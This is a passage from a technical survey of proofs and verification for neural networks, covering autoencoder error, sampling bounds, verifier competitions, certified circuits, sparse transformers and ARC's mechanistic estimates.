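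Later work supports the distinction between the two parts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on clinical text alone. These autoencoders had smaller errors than general-purpose ones, but a larger share of the error was unpredictable. This suggests that some of the predictable error consists of ordinary features that a general-purpose autoencoder lacks the capacity to represent. Shi and colleagues still consider it an open question where the part that doesn't shrink comes from.

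Researchers have also compared these errors with random noise, much as Gross and colleagues did for the max-of-four network. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that an autoencoder's errors harm a model more than random changes of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that this difference disappears if the random changes point from one real activation toward another. So whether an error looks worse than noise can depend on the kind of noise used.

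Even the predictable part of the error is hard to use in a proof, because the formula for it depends on the real activation, which a compact proof is supposed to avoid computing for every input.

The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a language model's representations of concepts into two parts. The smaller part, built from directions that strongly affect the model's output, typically held only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping this part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. A bound based on size alone would allow more error for omitting the remainder than for omitting the smaller part. An autoencoder could also reproduce over 90% of the variation and still miss the part that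 most affects the output.

### Removing, explaining, estimating or sampling the error

Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides from a talk on the max-of-four research, lists fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as possible ways to deal with noise. It lists the exponential growth of errors with the number of layers as a separate open problem.

Fine-tuning trains the network further to shrink the noise, but the guarantee then applies to the altered network instead of the original. Heuristic arguments estimate the effect of the noise by assuming that unexplained quantities are unrelated, so they provide no guarantee. Researchers can also keep looking for an explanation of the noise, which would keep the full guarantee for the original network but could make the proof longer. If Gross and colleagues' conjecture is right, there is often no short explanation to find.

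Sampling keeps the original network but gives a level of confidence instead of certainty. On AXRP, Filan suggested computing only a few randomly chosen entries of the product of the remainders. The randomness comes from the choice of entries, so we don't have to assume that the weights are random. Gross called it a great approach and said he was looking for someone to work on it with him.

If we check 300 of the 4,096 entries in the max-of-four network's table and all are below some limit, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the entries, or 41, exceed it. The required sample doesn't grow with the table, so 300 entries would support the same percentage claim about a model with 50,000 tokens and a table of 2.5 billion entries.

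However, this limits only the number of entries that are too large, and any of the 41 could be enormous. If only one entry were too large, we would have to check 95% of the table to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works better for estimating average accuracy, where a few bad entries may affect only a few inputs, than for ruling out rare disasters.

Ordinary testing already gives a statistical guarantee without explaining how the network works. If a network answers all 300 of 300 random inputs correctly, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy on such inputs is at least 99%. Sampling the noise is therefore worth the extra effort only if the explained part of the network makes the guarantee stronger or easier to obtain. Gross said he wanted to measure how the tightness of the bounds depends on the number of samples and the length of the rest of the proof, but hadn't worked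 through the details.

One difficulty he mentioned is that different paths through a network share some matrices. It isn't clear whether to reuse the samples from one path for another or draw new ones, or how to combine the results into a statement about the output. Nonlinear steps would make this harder, since there would no longer be a single table to sample from.

Filan also suggested using the average and spread of the sampled entries to judge how large the unsampled ones are likely to be. This could give a much tighter result from the same sample, but only if the unsampled entries follow a similar distribution. The result is then an estimate that depends on that assumption. Gross sees ARC's work on heuristic arguments similarly, as combining proofs about the structured parts of a network with sampling or default assumptions about the rest, though he stressed that ARC doesn't describe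 it that way.

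## General-purpose neural network verifiers compared with proofs from mechanisms

Computer scientists also prove things about neural networks without explaining how the networks work. They use programs called *verifiers*, which take a network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. For an image classifier, the region might be all images in which every color value is within 1/255 of its value in a given photo, and the property might be that the label stays the same. The verifier either proves the property, finds a *counterexample* (an input that violates it), or runs out of time.

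Worst-case errors compound in verifiers, as they do in compact proofs. Verifiers still work on much larger networks, mainly because they usually solve an easier problem.

### How a verifier bounds a network

Most verifiers use bound propagation, which carries guaranteed ranges of values through a network layer by layer. The simplest version, interval propagation, keeps only a smallest and a largest value for each neuron. As an example, take an invented network with one input x, between −1 and 1, whose output is the lead of the right answer over its only rival:

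```
layer 1:  a = ReLU(x),   b = ReLU(x)
layer 2:  lead = a − b + 0.25
```

The two neurons are identical, so the lead is always 0.25 and the right answer always wins. But interval propagation only records that a and b are each between 0 and 1. In layer 2 it combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives a lead of 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75, so it can't prove that the right answer wins. In the same way, it would give x − x a range from −1 to 1 for an x between 0 and 1, although x − x is always 0.

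*Linear relaxation* keeps track of some of the shared dependence on x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never below x/2 and never above (x + 1)/2. Using the lower line for a and the upper line for b gives:

```
lead ≥ x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = −0.25
```

The x terms cancel, and the bound improves from −0.75 to −0.25. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 or 1 would give −0.75 again, so some verifiers search for the best slopes. Others use *zonotopes*, representing every value as a weighted sum of shared variables, so that x − x cancels exactly. Each ReLU adds a new variable for its approximation error. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that limiting the number of variables saves time but makes the bounds less precise.

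Verifiers close the remaining gap with *branch and bound*. They split the problem into cases, bound each case, and keep splitting the ones they can't yet prove. If we split the example at x = 0, both ReLUs output x in one case and 0 in the other. The lead is exactly 0.25 in both cases, which completes the proof. However, each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce over a billion cases.

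One kind of exact solver uses mixed-integer programming. It represents each undecided ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and searches for values that violate the property. Another kind uses methods from logic, recording each combination of on and off neurons it finds to be impossible so that it never tries that combination again. With enough time, these methods and branch and bound can settle any such question about a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors.

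### The largest verified networks

An annual competition shows how far these methods scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples for the other 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear relaxation without branching or a graphics processor, proved only 544 properties.

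| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

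VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has more than 16,000 times as many parameters as the max-of-four network. The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how many of its neurons are undecided, meaning they could be on or off within the region. For one set of problems in the competition, existing networks were deliberately rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

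The vision transformers are by far the hardest networks in the table, although their designers had cut them to two or three layers and simplified the normalization step. Another verifier, ACT, solved all 200 transformer problems. This result is hard to interpret because the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a verifier that wrongly declared a property proved would rarely be caught. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

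*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to two parts of attention. The first is the attention score, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If x is between −1 and 1, then x times x is between 0 and 1, but a verifier that multiplies the two intervals gets −1 to 1. The second is softmax, whose outputs always add up to one. A verifier that keeps a separate range for each attention weight loses this constraint.

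*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to calculate the worst case exactly when each attention score can vary independently within a known range. The paper proves that in the worst case every score is at one end of its range. With 20 tokens, that still leaves about a million combinations, but sorting the tokens by their effect on the output reduces the number to check to roughly the number of tokens. The paper also proves that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores vary together, or how they vary with the values that attention averages, which a mechanistic explanation could supply.

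### Differences from compact proofs

A compact proof guarantees a network's average performance over a distribution, while a verifier usually proves that its answer is stable near one input. Researchers often repeat the check for every image in a test set. For one classifier in the competition report, they proved that 66% of 10,000 test images get the right label even if every color value changes by up to 2/255. The classifier labeled 84% of the unaltered images correctly. The proofs cover infinitely many inputs around the test images but give no guarantee about images that aren't close to one.

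Verifiers can cover all possible inputs when a network has only a few input variables. The competition includes safety checks for control systems with two to six inputs, and these cover every state in which the system might operate. Text is much harder to cover because the regions that verifiers check also contain points that don't correspond to any text. For example, some of the competition's networks classify sentences represented by 30 numbers, and each region is the smallest box that contains a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but these may be points that don't correspond to any sentence. The boxes play the same role as the relaxed inputs in a compact proof, which also include cases that can't occur.

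A general-purpose verifier uses a network's architecture and weights but no account of what the network has learned, so when it splits the inputs into cases, it has to find useful ones by trial and error. The cubic proof for the max-of-four network also splits the inputs into cases and bounds each one, much like branch and bound. But Gross and colleagues chose its cases in advance, using their knowledge that the network gets its answer by attending to one number, and their theorem about pure sequences lets one case cover many inputs.

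This makes it hard to predict how long verification will take. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of test images for one classifier and on 14.3% for a wider version of it, even though researchers had trained both to be easy to verify. The cubic proof takes the same amount of computation for all networks of the same size, and a badly behaved network gets a low bound instead of a timeout. But a failed compact proof is less informative in that it doesn't produce a specific input that the network gets wrong.

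Bounds from verifiers and bounds from mechanistic proofs both get looser with depth. Linear relaxation reduces this looseness by writing the bound on the output directly in terms of the input, so that some errors can cancel across layers. But every undecided ReLU still adds some error, and a deep network has too many of them to resolve by splitting. The max-of-four proofs that take the least compute use a max-row-difference trick, which discards the signs needed for errors to cancel. Ladner and Althoff report that bounds carried through the attention and MLP layers of a language model often become too loose to be useful.

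Verifiers clearly need less human work than compact proofs. Once written, a verifier runs on a new network with at most some changes to its settings, whereas a compact proof needs a new argument for each kind of task. Verifiers have also become much easier to write. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to create one called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, solving 3,108 problems.

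But the guarantee is only as reliable as the software. Eight of the 13 verifiers received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample, and α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to output a proof for each property, in a form that a separate program can check.

### Circuits that provably match the network

All the properties above concern a network's outputs. In 2026, researchers began using verifiers to check claims about internal mechanisms as well.

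Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and running the network on some examples. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's over whole regions of inputs. They put a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. A verifier can then prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a region.

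They also certify that the circuit works for any activations that the other components could produce on inputs in a given region, rather than only when those components are fixed at one value. This is a pessimal ablation restricted to that region.

To find a circuit, their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove agreement. The algorithm can stop too early. Suppose three components contribute y, x and −x to an output that should equal y. Removing any one of them changes the output, but removing x and −x together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the allowed activations, requiring both kinds of agreement prevents this problem, so that no group of components can be removed from the final circuit. They can also calculate a lower bound on the size of any circuit that meets the requirements,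 and some of their circuits are exactly that size, so no smaller ones exist.

They tested the method on small image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition. The table compares the circuits their algorithm found when it tested sampled inputs and when it required a proof.

| Images | Average size, tested | Tested circuits that hold for the whole region | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
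|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

The algorithm ensures that all the proved circuits hold for the whole region. The more interesting results are that most of the tested circuits fail close to the examples used to find them, and that a guarantee requires only slightly larger circuits. Proving a circuit takes much more computation than testing one, which takes less than a second. The guarantee also establishes only which components are sufficient, so someone still has to explain what the 19 filters compute.

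### Attention patterns that stay the same

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how attention heads in language models behave when every number in a text's embeddings can change slightly. It certifies which tokens get the most attention from a head, the minimum attention a chosen set of tokens gets, and how concentrated the attention is.

Their method keeps the product of Q and K as an exact polynomial wherever possible and uses the fact that attention weights add up to one. In one of their examples, the weights of three tokens have ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The three lowest values add up to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention. The ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

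Earlier research on GPT-2 had identified two first-layer heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as attending from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues checked them on 60 sentences with a repeated name. When each number in the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, they could prove that head 0.10's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for head 0.1 in only one. Even on the original sentences, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern in all 60 and head 0.1 in only 36, so their description of the difference between the heads as invisible when researchers inspect single inputs seems overstated.

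The changes are also very small. Zhang and colleagues report that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certified regions for GPT-2 therefore contain no sentence other than the original. They also tried regions that span five paraphrases of a sentence on BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model. Depending on the set of paraphrases, they could certify the main target in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for another.

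Zhang and colleagues prove their results for the first layer. For deeper layers, they replace everything below the layer with a linear approximation. In the reported results, they estimate the error of this approximation by sampling and multiply the estimate by 1.5 or 2 for safety. A sampled estimate doesn't give a guarantee, although they call all of their certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the error, but in a four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

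### Bounds on interpretable stand-ins

Ladner and Althoff bound the error of sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*, which researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model when interpreting it. The sparse autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, and the transcoders reproduce the output of an MLP. Ladner and Althoff subtract the stand-in's output from the output it should reproduce and treat the whole calculation as one network, much as Hadad and colleagues do with circuits. A verifier then proves an upper bound on the absolute value of every entry in the difference.

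For each layer, the method takes the activations produced by a sentence and its variations, and proves an upper limit on the gap between the layer and its stand-in across the entire region those activations span. A search for the worst case gives a lower limit on the largest gap. In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so the stand-ins there are less accurate, and the rise in the upper limit is not just due to loose bounds. The same method works on stand-ins for a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a model about ten times as large as GPT-2.

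They then retrained the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to make its gap easier to bound. Ordinary training reduces the error on individual activations. *Verification-aware training* also passes a whole region of activations through the stand-in at each step and penalizes the resulting range of errors. This reduced the proven limit by about 90%. The average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9, which should make the stand-in easier to read. GPT-2 itself didn't change, so the guarantee still applies to the original model.

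However, a small gap does not make the feature labels stable. After retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features stay in the top 20 when the wording changes. They think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is so sensitive to wording.

The regions come from sampled activations, and nobody has proved that every variation of the sentence stays inside them. Ladner and Althoff propose to fix this by proving that each block's outputs always fall within the region assumed for the next block. The guarantees for individual layers would then combine into one for the whole model. So far the regions are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

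### Combining the two approaches

Verifiers and compact proofs could work well together, because a verifier is good at bounding the part of a network that an explanation leaves out. Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with its network, and Ladner and Althoff compare a layer with its stand-in. Both comparisons bound a residual term without an argument written by hand for the particular network. An explanation, in turn, can greatly reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check.

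The modular addition networks might be a good place to try this. Yip and colleagues assume that every neuron's error has the same sign, which makes their error bounds loose. But for each group of neurons, the error depends on only two angles, whatever the size of the numbers. A verifier could divide the possible angles into small ranges and bound the error in each, which would let some of the errors cancel. This would make the proof longer, but the extra computation wouldn't have to grow with the number of possible inputs.

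Some work already combines an explanation with an exact solver. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), for example, checks a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, using 1,280 prompts and a GPT-2-sized model partly rebuilt for the purpose.

The two approaches do compete on networks small enough for both. If a general-purpose verifier could guarantee 95% accuracy on the max-of-four network with as little computation as the cubic proof, the mechanistic explanation used in that proof would add nothing to the guarantee. None of the 2026 papers makes such a comparison.

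For language models, the main obstacle to combining verifiers with proofs from mechanisms is that the new guarantees are all local. A bound on average performance would require regions that cover most of the texts a model might receive, and there are far too many texts to check one neighborhood at a time. The bound would need an explanation that applies to many texts at once, just as the theorem about pure sequences covers many inputs to the max-of-four network.

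## Training and rebuilding networks so that they can be verified

So far, researchers have mostly taken a trained network as given and looked for a better proof. Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so it can produce networks that are needlessly hard to prove anything about. Researchers can also change the network itself, by adding a second goal to its training or by replacing some of its parts with ones a solver can handle.

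### Training the error away

One proposal, listed in the slides from Topos Institute, is to fine-tune a network until its structureless error is gone. Gross told Filan on AXRP that this is meant for error that does nothing in the network. Interference from useful circuits can't go to zero, so he would try to handle it by rearranging the network to make what happens to work on average work systematically.

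A little training could greatly reduce the bound on error that has no effect on what a network does. In the max-of-four network, the bound on attention error is 97, or about 14 times the step between consecutive numbers. It comes from multiplying entries of four remainder matrices, so if fine-tuning halved every entry, the bound would shrink by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, to about 6, which is less than one step.

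Deleting the error might not make a network worse. Gross said he thinks the max-of-four network does better when only the rank-one part of its attention table remains. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that idealized weights gave a lower loss than the trained ones in the shuffle networks that fit their explanation.

However, nobody seems to have published a test of fine-tuning for this purpose, even on a toy network. In March 2025 Gross was advising projects on it, and he told Filan that he hadn't calculated how much shorter the proofs could get. Ladner and Althoff's verification-aware training changed only a stand-in for one layer, not the language model. The best evidence that training can make a network itself easier to verify comes from older work on image classifiers.

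### Fewer weights and fewer cases

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained small classifiers to be both accurate and easy to verify, which they call co-design. Their verifier uses mixed-integer programming, so its running time depends on the size of its system of equations and the number of undecided ReLUs.

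One way to speed this up is to make most of a network's weights exactly zero, which is called weight sparsity. A zero weight drops out of the equations, so each case takes less time to solve. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes unneeded weights toward zero, and then set every weight with a magnitude below 0.001 to zero. Small weights also limit how much a change in the image can change a neuron's input, so they should leave fewer neurons undecided.

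The other way is *ReLU stability*. A ReLU is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every allowed change to the image. A ReLU that stays on passes its input through unchanged, and one that stays off always outputs zero, so the verifier does not need to split either into cases.

A ReLU is either stable or not, and training needs something it can improve gradually. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a smooth penalty, based on the lowest and highest inputs that interval propagation allows for the ReLU:

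```
penalty = −tanh(1 + lowest × highest)
```

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If a ReLU's input is between 1 and 3, it is always on, and the penalty is −tanh(4), or almost −1. If the input is between −1 and 3, the ReLU can be on or off, and the penalty is −tanh(−2), or about 0.96.

The table gives their results for a classifier of handwritten digits when every pixel can change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Each row adds one measure to those above it.

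| Measure | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images with a proof | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on images altered to fool the network | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82% | 22 seconds |
| Deleting very small weights | 98.99% | 89% | 12 seconds |
| Removing ReLUs that are almost always on or almost always off | 98.94% | 92% | 6.4 seconds |
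| Penalty on undecided ReLUs | 98.68% | 94% | 0.5 seconds |

The first row uses only 100 images, with an hour for each, because the verifier was so slow. The other rows use 10,000 images and a two-minute limit. Overall, the solving time fell by a factor of about 6,000, and the classifier lost half a percentage point of accuracy.

The penalty on undecided ReLUs reduced accuracy more on harder problems. For small color photos with changes of up to 8/255, it raised the share of images with a proof from 7% to 20%, but accuracy on unaltered photos fell from 51% to 40%. A larger classifier was also harder to verify. When the pixels of the digits could change by up to 0.3, it withstood slightly more attacks than the small one, but the verifier finished a proof for only 60% of its images, compared with 81% for the small one.

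### Language models made mostly of zeros

Zero weights can help people understand a network, as well as help solvers verify it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of weights they kept from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model is connected to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

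To see whether this makes circuits simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicts code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely reduced performance.

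One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting new failures is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples used to develop it.

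Still, these results are about how readable the circuits are and how the models respond to ablation. Gao and colleagues didn't prove any bounds, and they say full confidence in the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

Weight sparsity should help with proofs, though, because a worst-case bound is less pessimistic when it sums fewer terms. If the contributions are small and have random signs, the worst-case total is about 100 times too large for 10,000 of them but only about 3 times too large for ten. These factors would still multiply from layer to layer, and nobody appears to have calculated such a bound for a weight-sparse transformer.

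Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient. Keeping fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better capability, but scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability remains difficult.

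### One weight at a time

Simple circuits for 20 chosen tasks don't show that the rest of a model is simple. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested randomly selected nonzero MLP weights instead of choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write short programs to describe those places.

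A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places it described recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The description also had to meet both thresholds reliably on text that had not been used to write it.

In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the weights had a description that passed on new text. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse model, 1.5% for a dense model of the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. Testing on new text matters a lot, because 12% of Pythia's weights passed on the text their descriptions came from.

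A description that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not what it does. A proof also has to account for the other 85% of the nonzero weights. Many of them have hardly any effect individually, but a large number of small unexplained effects makes a bound vacuous.

### Building a circuit that a solver can check

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani, an independent researcher, combined changes to a language model with proofs. Somani started from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and replaced three kinds of component that solvers have difficulty handling.

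| Component | Difficulty | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponentials | Sparsemax, which is made of straight-line pieces and gives many tokens exactly zero attention |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | A curve instead of straight lines | LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant instead of replacing them with zero |
| LayerNorm, which rescales a list of numbers according to their spread | Square roots and division | Multiplication by fixed numbers, merged into the neighboring matrices |

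Somani removed the 25 LayerNorms one at a time over 5,000 extra training steps, and the model's loss on web text rose by only 0.0087. The earlier changes had also raised the loss, nearly all of it because of sparsemax. With those changes included, the loss was 0.0716 higher than that of a standard model Somani trained on the same data. This is equivalent to a rise from 23.0 to 24.7 in *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

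Somani then looked for small circuits that already existed in this model, both for closing a quotation with the right mark and for choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For brackets, the first two circuits were right on 247 and 255 of 256 new prompts. A third was right on all 512 prompts in a larger test, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it explained very little.

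Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference has more to do with how this model learned the tasks than with how hard they are. Anyone hoping to verify a particular behavior therefore can't assume that the circuit will be simple because the task is.

Somani tried to build an exact circuit for quotation marks instead of finding one. Short programs that select tokens by their identity and position set new attention patterns for two attention heads in an earlier quotation circuit. At first the altered model got 23 of 1,280 prompts wrong. Retraining the whole model eventually fixed these errors, but removing both programs then didn't change any of its decisions, because the model had learned to close quotations without them.

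Even before the programs went in, the model could make most of these decisions without the two heads. When Somani ablated them in that original model, 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions were still correct. Retraining only had to extend this backup route to the other 24 prompts.

To prevent this, Somani froze the rest of the model and trained only the V and O matrices of the two programmed heads. Removing the programs then removes everything that training can change, so training can't create a new way around them. The old backup route remains but can't grow. This version got all 1,280 prompts right, and one of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to the remaining programmed head, and from that head to the logits. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing strings has much the same layout.

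Somani's verifier took 67 seconds to prove four properties of this circuit in exact arithmetic. The circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, and its choice doesn't depend on irrelevant content. Each of the three connections is necessary for 640 of the prompts. Finally, the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. This last property covers infinitely many cases, but with LayerNorm gone, only the matrix U comes after that point, and a formula gives the exact limit for each prompt:

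```
largest safe change = (lead of the right mark)
                      / (sum over k of |U[k, right] − U[k, wrong]|)
```

For example, if the right mark leads by 3 logits and the sum is 150, changes of less than 0.02 are safe. The smallest limit across the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

These proofs cover a circuit in a model of GPT-2's size, but they aren't compact. The verifier goes through the prompts one at a time, and Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on each prompt would be enough to check its choices. The proofs also cover only a choice between two tokens, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The full model was also right on all 1,280 prompts when tested, but the proofs don't cover it. The solver found a counterexample on an artificial prompt outside the 1,280.

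Somani also used a solver to test explanations of two circuits derived from the weight-sparse models, without altering the circuits. For each circuit, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate it, then used the solver to check whether a proposed program always agreed with the imitation. The program for brackets agreed on every input in a limited set. The program for quotation marks had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which the program chose the wrong mark. These results are probably the closest anyone has come to a proof about a weight-sparse transformer, but they apply only to the imitations. As a next step, Somani suggests training a sparse model and then rebuilding its circuits.

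### A guarantee for a different model

People want guarantees about the models they use, but all of these methods give guarantees about a model altered to make the proof possible. How much this matters depends on how much the alteration worsens the model's performance or increases the compute it needs. Anyone who needs to read handwritten digits could use the classifier that Xiao and colleagues trained, but nobody would replace a commercial language model with one that needs at least 100 times as much compute. Somani's final model is only slightly worse than the version without the programs, with a perplexity of 25.6 instead of 24.7, but the proofs cover so little of its behavior that a user would gain almost nothing from them.

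Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one without changing the dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate the activations at each stage of one model into those of the other. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single." The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark when they translated this change into it. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

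In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a matrix in an existing model by the product of two sparse matrices, without using a second model. Their method needs less than 1% as much data as competing methods. They applied it to one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2. For GPT-2 they had to fine-tune the sparse matrices afterwards, because the errors from separate matrices can accumulate.

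Both methods bring the explanation closer to the model people use, but neither has led to a proof. A guarantee about the dense model would require a bound on the residual, which is the difference between the dense model and its sparse counterpart. Finding that bound raises the same problem that changing the network was supposed to avoid.

Gross largely accepts the objection for current models. He told Filan that he doesn't expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers train the models to be more interpretable. Without such training, he thinks a proof would amount to running the model on nearly every input and skipping a few near-duplicates. But where the stakes are extremely high, he thinks developers might be willing to change a model to match a partial explanation of it. He sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about such models, though he expects the proofs to take a lot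 of difficult work.

This reply is more plausible for some changes than for others. In Somani's experiments, using LeakyReLU barely affected performance and removing LayerNorm reduced it only slightly, so developers might adopt both changes if the results hold for larger models. Weight sparsity requires far too much compute for a general-purpose model. Gao and colleagues say it is infeasible to use their method to train an interpretable frontier model or to explain an existing one completely. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to study, or connecting a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception.

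Somani's failed retraining points to another risk, because the model met its training goal without using the part that was easy to verify. Any proof about that part would still have been valid, but it would not have explained how the model made its decisions. Somani could stop the model from learning new ways around that part by freezing the rest of the model, which had already finished learning. Developers training a large model to be verifiable from the start can't do that, so they would need another way to ensure that the model relies on the parts they can verify.

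## Replacing worst-case bounds with mechanistic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives up guarantees instead of changing networks to get them. Its researchers still deduce a network's average behavior from its weights, without sampling its outputs, but the resulting *mechanistic estimate* can be wrong.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long made estimates like this about prime numbers. The American Mathematical Society's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* explains that near a large number x, about 1 in ln x numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one number in 14.

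Suppose we want to estimate how many twin primes there are below a million, meaning pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The simplest way is to assume that whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 2 is prime, multiply the two probabilities, and add up the products for every n below a million. This gives about 6,250 pairs.

But the two are related. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2, not the 1/4 used in the simple estimate. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. The chance that neither number is divisible by 3 is 1/3, not 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to about 9,400. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the larger primes bring it to 8,248. The actual number is 8,169.

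Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, gave this way of reasoning its name. Its starting point is a default for the average of a product:

```
E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],   unless we know how X and Y are related
```

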